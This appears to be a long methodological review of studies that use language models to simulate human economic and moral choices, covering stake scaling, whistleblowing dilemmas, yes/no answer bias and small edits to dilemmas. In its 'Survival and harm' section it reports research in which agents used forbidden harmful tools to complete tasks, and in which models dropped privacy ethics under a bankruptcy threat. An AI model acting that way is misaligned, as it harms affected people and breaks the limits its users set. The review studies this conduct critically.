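| GPT-4 | 49 / 17 | 48 / 18 | 50 / 32 | 48 / 25 | 49 / 20 |
| GPT-4o | 48 / 35 | 46 / 36 | 43 / 37 | 47 / 28 | 47 / 37 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 / 39 | 50 / 40 | 20 / 40 | 35 / 30 | 50 / 35 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 / 5 | 47 / <1 | 31 / 19 | 45 / <1 | 25 / <1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6 / 6 | 14 / 1 | 12 / <1 | <1 / <1 | 2 / 0 |

(The study's list of model identifiers shows GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 where its text has GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so it is uncertain which versions answered.)

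The first five models offered more when the other player had a veto, except for GPT-3.5 at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues call these five strategic and conclude that the other five failed to distinguish between games with and without a veto.

That conclusion is too strong for some of the models. A model that overlooked the veto would give about the same in both games, but Kimi K1.5 gave away 47% of 200 rupees as a dictator and offered only one rupee as a proposer. It clearly responded to some difference between the games, which may have been the instructions. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders react to low offers, so they wrote instructions that encouraged proposers to make them. Both prompts include the statement that "a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount", but the ultimatum prompt also includes a long argument that a responder who wants money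 will accept anything above zero. A model that believes this should offer one rupee. The comparison between the games therefore mixes the effect of possible refusal with the effect of stronger encouragement to make low offers.

The same instructions explain why the human average in this experiment was 19% rather than the usual 40%. The 12% figure at the highest stake offered to humans also comes from only 24 proposers.

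Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers, as a percentage of the stake, fell at every step, as people's did. Polachek and colleagues suggest that it may take the value of the stakes into account. A simpler explanation is that it offered a token amount. A proposer who always offers one rupee gives 5% of 20 rupees but only 0.5% of 200, so the percentage falls even if the proposer ignores the stakes. Gemini's average offers come to roughly 1 rupee out of 20, 3 out of 200 and 6 out of 2,000.

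In a regression, each tenfold increase in the stake lowered people's offers by about 4.6 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by about 4.4, the closest match among the models. But Opus's offers were erratic, rising to 37% at 200 rupees and then falling to 8% at 2,000. Its trend shrank to 0.5 points when the prompt ended with "Respond as if you are human", even though the prompt already opened with almost the same instruction. Repeating the instruction next to the question also made Opus more generous overall.

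Sonnet 4.5 shows why repeated answers are a poor guide to how the sum at stake affects choices. As a dictator, it gave exactly half in all 300 answers at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, and exactly a fifth in all 300 answers at 2,000. Sampling error cannot explain this difference, but nobody knows whether it would remain if the sum were 2,100 rupees instead of 2,000, or if the instruction were reworded.

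### Larger penalties over ten rounds

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and were told when it would end. Each player was meant to keep its own penalties low. Mutual cooperation gave each player a penalty of 2, and mutual defection gave each 6. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The experiment multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. It tested every combination of the three scales, three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large), five languages, and instructions for each player to be cooperative or selfish, for a total of 1,800 games.

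A classifier then compared each player's moves with four standard strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, copying the other player's last move, and repeating a move that went well while changing one that went badly. Always defecting made up about 39% of the classified strategies at the smallest scale and 18% at the largest. Its share fell from 49% to 21% for GPT-4o but hardly changed for Mistral Large. Scale had a modest overall effect, accounting for 2.5% of the variance in a numerical coding of the strategies.

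The study contrasts this with an evolutionary model in which players copy more successful neighbours. There, always defecting takes over as the scale rises, reaching 97%. This happens because the chance of copying a neighbour depends on the absolute difference in payoffs, so multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as making the imitators ten times as sensitive to them. Larger penalties do not make defection relatively more attractive. Language models do not learn by imitation between rounds, so there was little reason to expect them to follow this prediction.

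Several differences in design could explain why larger numbers went with more cooperation here and with less among Yamagishi's students:

- **Repetition.** If large numbers prompt a model to think harder, harder thinking favours defection in a single game with a stranger. Over ten rounds, it may favour cooperation that the other player can return. At the two larger scales GPT-4o began cooperatively and drifted towards defection, while Claude drifted towards cooperation.
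- **Money or penalties.** The students stood to gain yen. The models were trying to avoid penalties, which the study describes as years in prison, and a large loss may call for caution where a large gain invites greed.
- **Size of the change.** The yen rose fourfold and the penalties a hundredfold. Most of the shift in the penalty game came between the scales 0.1 and 1.
- **Models.** No model took part in both experiments. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and DeepSeek-R1 played for yen, and all the models in both are old by now.

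Language is a less likely cause, because always defecting became less common in all five languages as the stakes rose. The decline was clearest in French and Vietnamese and least clear in Arabic.

A replication with three small open models makes it harder to attribute the result to the stakes. Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B played 30 rounds at six penalty scales, from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation peaked at scales of 1 and 10, then levelled off or fell. In Qwen3, for instance, always defecting made up 42.5% of the strategies at a scale of 0.1, fell at the middle scales, and rose again to 26–29% at 100 and 1,000. The penalties at the middle scales are also whole numbers of ordinary size. At the extremes they become 0.02 or 10,000, which rarely appear in texts about the prisoner's dilemma. Familiar-looking numbers could therefore produce the same curve as a preference for moderate stakes.

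An experiment could separate these explanations by testing the same models at the same scales in both one-shot and repeated play, with the payoffs given once as money and once as penalties. It should also include scales such as 3 and 7, which change the numbers without making them very small or very large.

### What else a number changes

Even with all of that fixed, a larger number may change what a model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia analysed this problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) by varying a product's price and asking whether a simulated shopper would buy it. In a real randomized experiment, the price is unrelated to the shopper's income or the prices of rival products. But a model given only one price has to fill in the other details, and a high price may suggest a wealthier customer or a more expensive shop. They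 found that the resulting demand estimates could be implausible.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a shopper has a 50% chance of buying a drink at its usual price, and the chance falls by 20 points for each dollar above that price and rises by 20 points for each dollar below it. If the usual price is $3, raising the price from $2 to $4 cuts the chance from 70% to 30%. Now suppose the model assumes a usual price halfway between $3 and the price in the prompt. The assumed usual price is then $2.50 when the drink costs $2 and $3.50 when it costs $4, so the chance falls only from 60% to 40%. If the model assumes that the stated price is the usual one, the chance stays at 50% and price seems not to matter. In each case, the model's answers are correct for the usual price it assumed.

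Gui and Toubia point out that stating the missing facts, such as the usual price, makes them unnaturally prominent, so the simulated shopper may attend to things a real one would ignore. They see more promise in telling the model about the design, for example that the experimenter drew the price at random. A high price then carries no information about the shop or the customer.

A drawback of disclosure is that it reveals to the model what the experiment is about. Researchers normally hide this from human participants, who may otherwise give the answer they think is wanted. A prompt that says the sum was drawn from 100, 200 and 400 yen also lets the model see whether its own sum is small or large relative to the others. Yamagishi's students responded to the sum only when they could make that comparison, so disclosure might create the effect that the experimenter set out to measure.

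Political scientists had met the same problem with human respondents. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey noted that calling a fictional country a democracy also changes where people think it is. They say an experiment satisfies information equivalence if changing the stated feature leaves beliefs about all background features unchanged. To check this, they recommend placebo tests, which ask respondents about background facts that should be the same in every condition. They also tried several remedies. A general request to respondents did not help. Adding details balanced beliefs across conditions about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Describing a natural experiment within the story, so that chance decides the feature, could balance all background beliefs, but it raised other problems.

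The rupee experiment would probably fail a placebo test. In its prompt, a 15-minute study pays out in cash, which is much easier to believe with 20 rupees than with 200,000. A model might reasonably treat the larger sum as hypothetical, or as a sign that the responder badly needs it. The experimenter could check by asking the model, in separate sessions, how likely the payment is to be real, how poor the responder is, and what share the responder would accept.

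The same problem is clearer with prior wealth. In the Indian experiment, some participants had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, and others had no chance to. The earnings had no significant effect on their offers. Polachek and colleagues represented the two groups by telling models they had either 493 or 0 "Rupees in wealth". But a villager who earned nothing in a task still has a home and perhaps some savings, while the prompt describes someone with nothing. Nine of the ten models offered less when they had the 493 rupees, and offers from GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 fell by about 15 points. Because the two experiments varied different things, these results don't show that models are more sensitive to wealth than people are.

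### Survival and harm

In the yen game, the stake is the money the decider gives up by cooperating. Other experiments raise the stakes by putting the decider at risk of ruin or by making misconduct more harmful to others, and there is no reason to expect these different stakes to affect choices in the same direction.

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) added a threat of bankruptcy to repeated games about business ethics. Their framework, MoralSim, includes a prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies that can train on private data to attract more users. If only one does, it gets 75% of the market. If both do, a scandal shrinks the market to 60 users, which they share equally. In half the experiments, a company whose profit falls below 20 in any month goes out of business.

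With 72 users, the four payoffs are 54 for exploiting the other company, 36 for mutual restraint, 30 for mutual violation and 18 for being exploited. The threshold means that a company survives with any of the first three payoffs but fails with the last. Unlike multiplying the payoffs, adding the threshold changes the structure of the game.

All nine models behaved less ethically on average when bankruptcy was possible, though not in every setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed one of the largest drops in the data-privacy game. Against a rival that always respected privacy, Claude also respected it in 100% of rounds without the threat of bankruptcy and in 1.7% with it. The rival never exploited Claude, so Claude was not reacting to actual losses. It may have been guarding against betrayal, or the mention of bankruptcy may have suggested a more ruthless kind of story. Some other models reacted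 much less. In a statistical model that predicted each model's behaviour from the experimental conditions, the threat accounted for 14% of the total importance for Claude and about 2% for GPT-4o, which was not distinguishable from zero.

When the stakes are the harm that misconduct would cause, a well-behaved model should become more careful as they grow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, studied toxic proactivity, their term for agents breaking ethical rules to stay useful. In each scenario, the agent had three acceptable tools and three harmful ones, and the researchers counted how often it used the harmful tool that ended the task. It did so in 70.3% of runs when lives or enormous losses were at stake, and in 88.2% when the worst outcome was something like a small fine. It first took another harmful step to prepare for this in 33.5% of the high-stakes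 runs and 58.8% of the low-stakes runs.

Wang and colleagues infer that agents take more liberties when the consequences of a violation seem minor. The direction is plausible, but their software passed the level of stakes to the program that generated the scenarios, so the stories may also differ in other ways, as Robinson and Burden's stories about allies and enemies did. Hiding an error that might kill a patient is also worse than hiding one that might lead to a fine, so the violation rates at high and low stakes do not describe equally wrong acts. Similarly, when a model must decide whether to report a crime, the crime's severity affects both what is at stake and how wrong it is to stay silent. Minimal pairs that differ only in the stated consequence would remove the other differences between the stories, and the experimenter could then ask separately how wrong the act is and how likely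 the harm is.

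## Reporting a stranger, a friend or a relative

Someone who sees a friend commit a crime can report it out of fairness or keep quiet out of loyalty. Psychologists call this choice the whistleblower's dilemma. It suits a factorial design because researchers can independently vary how serious the crime is and how close the culprit is to the witness.

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 83 people about seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner. For each offence, people rated how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close family member. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), the average ratings were 5.32, 5.02, 4.48 and 4.27, in that order.

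In a second experiment, 142 people first wrote short essays arguing either that fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. Those who had argued for fairness were more willing to report a family member (4.44 against 3.56), but the two groups hardly differed on strangers (5.48 against 5.37). Waytz and colleagues repeated this with 151 people, presenting the essays and the ratings as two separate studies to make the purpose less obvious. This time the essays had a smaller effect, and their interaction with closeness was at best marginally significant. The effect of closeness was as strong as before.

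### One template and three questions

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, gave the dilemma to six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B. They crossed four levels of severity with four levels of closeness, and also varied the question at the end.

The main template reads "Someone witnesses ..., and the person involved happens to be ...", with a crime in the first gap and a relationship in the second. One prompt might combine "repeatedly punching a person leaving visible injuries" with "their best friend" and the question "Do you report it in that situation?" The other two questions are whether it is right to report it and whether people report it. Every prompt ends with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" and then give a reason.

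GPT-4 wrote the crimes, and the researchers checked them by hand. These are some of the scenarios:

| Severity | Assault | Fraud | Burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A shove in a hallway | $20 added to a travel expense | Small goods taken through an open back door |
| Moderate | One blow that leaves a bruise | $200 spread over several receipts | Boxed goods taken after lifting a latch |
| Major | Repeated punches and visible injuries | $2,000 with altered invoices | A smashed glass door and emptied shelves |
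| Critical | Fractures that need hospital care | $20,000 with fabricated vendor slips | A cut security gate and cleared stockrooms |

The severity levels differ in several ways at once. In the fraud column, the sum grows tenfold at each step and the deceit becomes more elaborate, so the results can't show which of the two matters.

Each of the 16 combinations of severity and closeness has 27 prompts, one for every combination of three types of crime, three wordings of the crime and three wordings of the relationship. That makes 432 prompts per question and 1,296 across the three questions.

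### How the answer depends on the question

For all six models and all three questions, reporting rose with severity and fell with closeness. Kim and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, citing Waytz and colleagues and a 2023 study by West, Huff and Saldana on how crime severity and relational distance affect bystanders. Among the models, though, the size of the closeness effect depended heavily on the question.

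| Question | "Yes" answers | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Median above 90% in every model | Very small |
| Do people report it? | About 50% on average | Large |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% on average | Small |

In one prompt, a person's best friend breaks into a home and steals the valuables. o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right but that people don't do it, because loyalty to a friend may override the impulse to report.

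The question is therefore a separate factor, and the effect of closeness depends on it. Closeness barely changes the models' answers about what is right, but it has a large effect on their answers about what people do. An experimenter who asked only one of these questions would misjudge how much closeness matters, and averaging over all three questions would hide the difference.

The gap doesn't depend on this exact wording. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier version of the study, used questions such as "Would you report it?" and "Would people in that position report it?", and models again said they would report more often than they expected people to. But not every model shows the gap. Kim and colleagues also tested four versions of the open model OLMo, and one of them reversed it, answering "yes" to 58% of the questions about what is right, 75% of those about what people do and 60% of those about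 its own decision.

Kim and colleagues call the gap an inconsistency and worry that models follow rigid rules despite accurately predicting how people behave. That seems too harsh, because a model can predict that most people would cover for a friend and still judge that they shouldn't, without contradiction. People may well hold the same pair of views. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) examined whether people think it right to protect those close to them, and its title suggests a similar gap.

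Closeness might also hardly affect the model's own decision for a simpler reason, which is that the culprit is "their" best friend, meaning the witness's, not the model's. Waytz and colleagues asked people about their own close friends. The model is asked "Do you report it?" about somebody else's friend, so reporting would not be disloyal. Changing "someone witnesses" to "you witness" and "their" to "your" would remove this confound.

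A manipulation check would also help, because "the person involved" in an assault could mean the victim. Two rewordings of the template mention no witness, so it is unclear whose friend the culprit is. Most models probably interpreted the prompts as intended, since reporting fell as closeness increased, but some of the 27 prompts in a cell may have worked less well than others.

DeepSeek's figures for its own decision are particularly uncertain because it gave a valid answer to only 82% of the "Do you report it?" prompts, while every other combination of model and question reached at least 99%. Kim and colleagues attribute invalid answers mainly to technical failures, but these should have affected DeepSeek's other two questions as well. If every invalid answer had been a decision not to report, a measured reporting rate of 95% would drop to 78%.

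### Predicting people with a "yes" or a "no"

A 50% rate on "Do people report it?" means that half of the model's answers were "yes", not that the model predicts half of all witnesses would report. Suppose a model predicts that 60 in 100 witnesses would report a stranger and 40 in 100 would report a friend. Its best one-word answers are "yes" for the stranger and "no" for the friend, so its rate drops from 100% to 0%, although its predictions differ by only 20 points. The yes-or-no question could therefore exaggerate the effect of closeness on the model's predictions. Asking how many witnesses out of 100 would report the crime would avoid this problem.

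Kim and colleagues compared the predictions with human answers in a pilot study of 80 scenarios. Four annotators judged each scenario, and all four agreed in 61% of cases. The models' rates ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as the annotators' rates, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. The paper reports the average difference between the rates as 25 points in the detailed results but 23 in the main text.

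But Kim and colleagues compared the models' predictions of what people *do* with the annotators' judgments of whether each case *should* be reported. The models' answers to those two questions differed so much that the comparison can't show whether the predictions were accurate. The high rank correlation is also weak evidence, because any respondent who takes a fracture more seriously than a shove will rank the cases in a similar order.

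### Small cells and high rates

With 27 prompts per cell, a rate near one half is imprecise. Its 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 27) = 1.96 × 0.096 ≈ 0.19

or 19 points either way, and the difference between two such cells is uncertain by about 27 points. Even this assumes 27 independent scenarios, when there are really three crimes in nine variants each. If answers about the same crime had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 and the 19 points would become 35. The main text mentions three runs per prompt and the appendix only one, but extra runs would not add scenarios anyway.

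The overall trends are more reliable. Averaging over severity gives each level of closeness 108 prompts per question, which cuts the 19-point margin of error to about 9 points, and the trends ran in the same direction in six models. But all six were given the same texts, so their agreement doesn't show that other crimes or phrasings would give the same result.

Rates near 100% have a different problem, called a ceiling effect. If a model already answers "yes" in almost every case, no factor can raise its rate much, and even a strong influence in the other direction may barely show. Suppose closeness divides the odds of reporting by eight. A rate of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) then falls 39 points to 11% (1 to 8), but a rate of 99% (99 to 1) falls only 6 or 7 points, to about 93%.

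The percentages could therefore look much as they do even if closeness affected the models' judgements of what is right as strongly as it affects their predictions. The small drop in percentage points is the relevant figure for someone who only wants to know how often a model will endorse reporting a relative, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the relationship. Testing that would require wrongs so minor that it's doubtful whether even a stranger should be reported for them, or a graded scale like the one Waytz and colleagues used.

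### When "yes" always means reporting

In all 1,296 prompts, "yes" means reporting, so a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question would look more willing to report than it is, and one that tends to answer "no" would look less willing.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 tended to answer "no" however a dilemma was worded. They asked about a choice and then about its opposite. In one example, someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help. The first question is whether the person leaves the call to help, and the second is whether the person stays on the call rather than help. A consistent respondent who says "no" to the first should say "yes" to the second, but the models too often said "no" to both. According to 404 Media's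 *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

The models also had a separate bias towards doing nothing. In dilemmas about helping others, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. Reporting a crime always requires action, so both biases would lower the reporting rates. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) explains that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without the additional chatbot training had neither.

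Asking about both reporting and keeping quiet lets an experimenter separate a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" from its decision. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you report it?" 40% of the time and "no" to "Do you keep quiet about it?" 70% of the time. Both answers mean reporting. The average, 55%, is a better estimate of its willingness to report than either figure alone, and the 30-point gap reflects its preference for "no".

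This comparison is easy to get wrong. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards "no", whatever "no" means in the question. But he compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models picked the second option in a neutral question, even where "no" stood for the first option. When his counts are paired by meaning, four of the five models lean towards "yes". Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to 38% of the questions that began "Do you agree" and to 92% of the same questions with "disagree". These figures add up to 130%, whereas a consistent respondent's would add up to 100%. The totals for three other models are between 120% and 128%, and GPT-4o's is 98%.

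Newer models have these biases too, though their form varies by model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas. He points out that a "yes" combines a word, a position on the page (usually first) and a verdict that affirms the question. Reversing both the question and the order of the options separates the effect of position from that of the word. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B then shows any preference for affirming the question.

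Huang measured each pull on a scale from −1 to +1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was pulled towards "no" (−0.91), with −0.70 coming from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question (−0.08), but with neutral labels it strongly preferred whichever option affirmed the question (+0.42). Reversing the question is therefore a useful check but can miss a large bias.

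A lean towards "yes" or "no" has the most influence when the model is undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's actual stance is θ, from −1 to +1. The pull of the wording is *m*, and its sign flips when the question is reversed. A small *s* means that the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other. Take *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2. At θ = 0, where the model has no preference, the two wordings give 27% and 73%. At θ = 0.8 they give 95% and 99%.

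A model's preference for answering "yes" or "no" could thus contribute to the gap between the answers to Kim and colleagues' questions. A preference for "no" would hardly change answers about whether reporting is right, where the models are nearly certain, but it could considerably lower the rate of "yes" answers about what people do. A preference for "yes" could instead have contributed to the high rate of "yes" answers about what is right, and the study included no reversed questions to rule this out.

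The formula also shows why a small bias on a fixed set of dilemmas can mislead. GPT-5.4 mini (without reasoning) and Gemini 3 Flash both seemed nearly unbiased in Huang's averages. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a bias would have shown. Gemini was close to undecided on only three, and the fitted curve suggests that its average hid two large biases, one towards the word "no" and one towards the first option.

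Huang instead lets the model state its decision in its own words and has another model classify the text. The model clearly committed to one course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and classifying models from two families agreed 99.3% of the time. This method removes the influence of the answer words, but a whistleblower experiment would still have to vary the question, because asking what is right is different from asking what people do.

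### Moral words in the stated reasons

Kim and colleagues also looked for moral values in the reasons the models gave. They used a dictionary that assigns words to categories such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and calculated each category's share of the moral words in an explanation. Loyalty had a larger share when the models were asked what people do, when the culprit was closer, and when the answer was not to report.

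Some of this results from how the dictionary classifies words. It counts "family" as a loyalty word, "theft" and "fraud" as fairness words and "punched" as a care word. An explanation that merely repeats that a family member committed theft therefore scores half loyalty and half fairness. The dictionary also puts "betraying" under loyalty but "betrayal" under fairness. The average explanation contains fewer than six moral words, so one or two can change its profile considerably. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns with a trained classifier that scores the whole text, but a classifier may also be influenced by a mention of family.

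Counting the words better would still not show why a model answered as it did. The required format puts the answer before the explanation, so the words in the explanation cannot have produced the answer. Some of these models reason before they answer, but the count covers only the explanation afterwards. Kim and colleagues say they treat the words as a description of what the model emphasizes, without implying that any value drives the decision.

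Waytz and colleagues' essay experiments came closer to identifying a cause, because they changed how people weighed loyalty against fairness and then measured their willingness to report. Researchers could run a similar experiment on models by adding to each scenario a passage favouring loyalty, a passage favouring fairness, or a neutral passage of the same length. If loyalty matters to the decision, the passage should affect decisions about reporting a relative more than decisions about reporting a stranger.

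## Small edits to moral dilemmas, compared with human answers

Researchers can also compare models with people by adding a few words to a scenario and measuring how much the answers change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using a dataset they call Contextual MoralChoice. They started from an existing collection of dilemmas about ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not deceive", and kept those in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two options breaks the rule.

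In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The reader can kill him or refuse. GPT-4o wrote up to three edits of each dilemma, all meant to make breaking the rule more acceptable without changing the two options.

| Version | Change to the hostage story | Dilemmas | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 302 | 36 |
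| Consequences | Killing him "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" | 269 | 46 |
| Suffering | A recording carries the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas" | 138 | 49 |
| Close person | The hostages are "your family" | 178 | 38 |

Not every edit suits every dilemma. For example, a story that involves only one person has no stranger to replace with a relative. Only 108 dilemmas have all three edits.

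Sauter and Schirmer gave these texts to 22 models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off. Each model answered each version 60 times in separate sessions, ten times for each combination of three ways of asking and two orders of the options.

### From sixty answers to an average effect

The contextual preference shift is the probability of breaking the rule in the edited dilemma minus the probability in the base dilemma. Suppose a model answers the base dilemma 20 times for each of three ways of asking, and chooses to kill the gang leader in 4, 6 and 2 of those answers, an average rate of 20%. When the text also mentions the consequences, the counts rise to 7, 8 and 6, an average rate of 35%, so the shift is 15 percentage points.

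With 60 answers on each side, that 15-point shift is uncertain by about plus or minus 16 points, so any conclusion has to rest on many dilemmas. If a second dilemma stays at 5% and a third rises from 60% to 66%, the three shifts average (15 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 7 points. Subtracting the average base rate (28.3%) from the average edited rate (35.3%) also gives 7. This difference between two means is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the main effect that conjoint experiments report.

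It is a narrow kind of AMCE, however, because no dilemma contains more than one edit. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the design therefore can't show whether, for example, vivid suffering matters less when the victim is the reader's own child.

### What moved the models

In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The edits pushed nearly all the models towards breaking it, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models generally responded most to consequences, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and relationships.

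The three averages cover different sets of dilemmas, which could distort the ranking, but the order is the same in the 108 dilemmas that have all three edits. Weighting the published figures for each developer by its number of models gives average shifts of about 10 points for consequences, 6 for suffering and 5 for a close person.

Switching reasoning on made little difference to GPT-5.1, whose answers shifted by 3 to 6 points with or without it. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning reduced the effect of consequences from 17.5 to 11.6 points. Sauter and Schirmer tested only these two models with reasoning, so the main results may not reflect how the strongest models behave as people now use them.

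Some individual dilemmas produced much larger shifts. In one, the reader decides whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, people's answers shifted moderately, while some models switched completely from one option to the other.

The edits hardly changed models' answers when a scenario contained an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians are in danger. People's answers shifted a lot in these scenarios, whichever edit they read. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat the order as binding. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading a few dilemmas that also differ in other ways. A direct test would be to add an order to half the versions of every dilemma and check whether the other edits then have smaller effects.

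### What moved people

For the human comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, seeing one of the four versions of each. They chose to break the rule 57% of the time in the base versions. The table shows how many percentage points each edit added. The models' column averages the published shifts for the four moral rules the survey covered.

| Edit | People | 95% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
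| Consequences | 8.3 | 4 to 13 | 9.5 |
| Suffering | 10.5 | 4 to 18 | 7.4 |
| Close person | 12.2 | 5 to 19 | 5.8 |

The three edits rank in the opposite order for people and models, and Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the two groups are most affected by different edits. They suggest that people respond intuitively to suffering and family ties, whereas models respond to reasons stated outright in the text. But the human intervals overlap widely, and each model average falls inside the human interval for the same edit. The survey is therefore good evidence that all three edits affect people, but weak evidence about which one affects them most.

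The respondents were also unpaid volunteers, 71% of them under 35 and 86% culturally European. They were asked to go with their gut feeling, which may have led them to give more weight to suffering and relationships than to consequences. Researchers could measure the effect of this instruction by giving half the respondents a minute to think.

Sauter and Schirmer also report that a model can agree with people about the base dilemmas, yet edits can shift its answers in different dilemmas than they shift people's. GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict (break the rule, keep it or undecided) most often, in 65% of the base dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched it in only 35%. But when the edit concerned consequences or suffering, OpenHermes was closer to people in which dilemmas shifted, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

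These correlations are very noisy. If the 132 people divided evenly, about 33 read each version of a dilemma. Chance alone would then make the measured human shifts vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points. The published effect sizes imply observed standard deviations of about 11 points for consequences, 15 for suffering and 16 for a close person. Sampling error may therefore explain much of the pattern that the models failed to match, and perhaps nearly all of it for consequences. Only 6 of the 66 correlations exceed 0.45, which is roughly the level needed to distinguish a correlation across 20 dilemmas from zero.

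### Why effects are a stricter test than averages

Comparing effects is still a sound idea. Suppose people break a rule 40% of the time for a stranger and 60% of the time for a friend. A model that ignores the relationship and breaks the rule 50% of the time in both cases matches the human average, but the relationship changes its rate by 0 points instead of 20. A model with rates of 20% and 40% matches the human effect, although its average is 20 points too low. Matching people on effects is harder to do by accident, because the model has to respond to the same features by the same amount.

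Effects measured in percentage points can mislead when base rates differ, as with the ceiling effect in the answers about reporting crimes. A model that almost always follows the rule may seem less responsive than people even if an edit changes its odds of following the rule as much as it changes theirs.

The human figure also averages over people who disagree, while the model's figure comes from repeated answers by one model. If 80% of people spare a human and 20% spare a pet, the effect is 60 points. A model that always makes the majority choice has an effect of 100. It would look as if the model valued humans over pets more strongly than people do, when it may only be more consistent.

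The earlier work is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced most of the models it tested. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 206 stories about causes and moral permissibility from 24 cognitive science papers, collected 25 human answers to each, and estimated AMCEs for people and models. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they weighted the features differently from people. For example, people tend to name whoever broke a rule as the cause of an accident, whereas ChatGPT tended to pick whatever was statistically unusual. The stories came from many experiments, so comparing two levels of a feature usually also meant comparing different plots. Contextual MoralChoice avoids this by comparing each story with an edited version of itself.

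The other historical line of work used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, generated 50,000 such scenarios that varied nine features, and gave them all to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and 10,000 of them to GPT-4. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended this to 52 models. Models often preferred the same groups as people did, but more strongly. GPT-4's effect for sparing humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. The gap could be the consistency effect just described, but that effect doesn't explain why GPT-4 slightly favoured less fit people over fitter ones when human respondents did the reverse.

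Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured the gap for 75 model configurations as the straight-line distance between the nine human effects and the nine model effects. The distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size, and reasoning models were closer to people. A single distance makes such trends easy to track, but it doesn't distinguish exaggerated preferences from reversed ones.

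### Similar judgements of a whistleblower, different motives

A model that reproduces an effect on one question may fail on a related one. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a published experiment in which a physician learns that a colleague billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. The physician either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

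| Rating | 125 people | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

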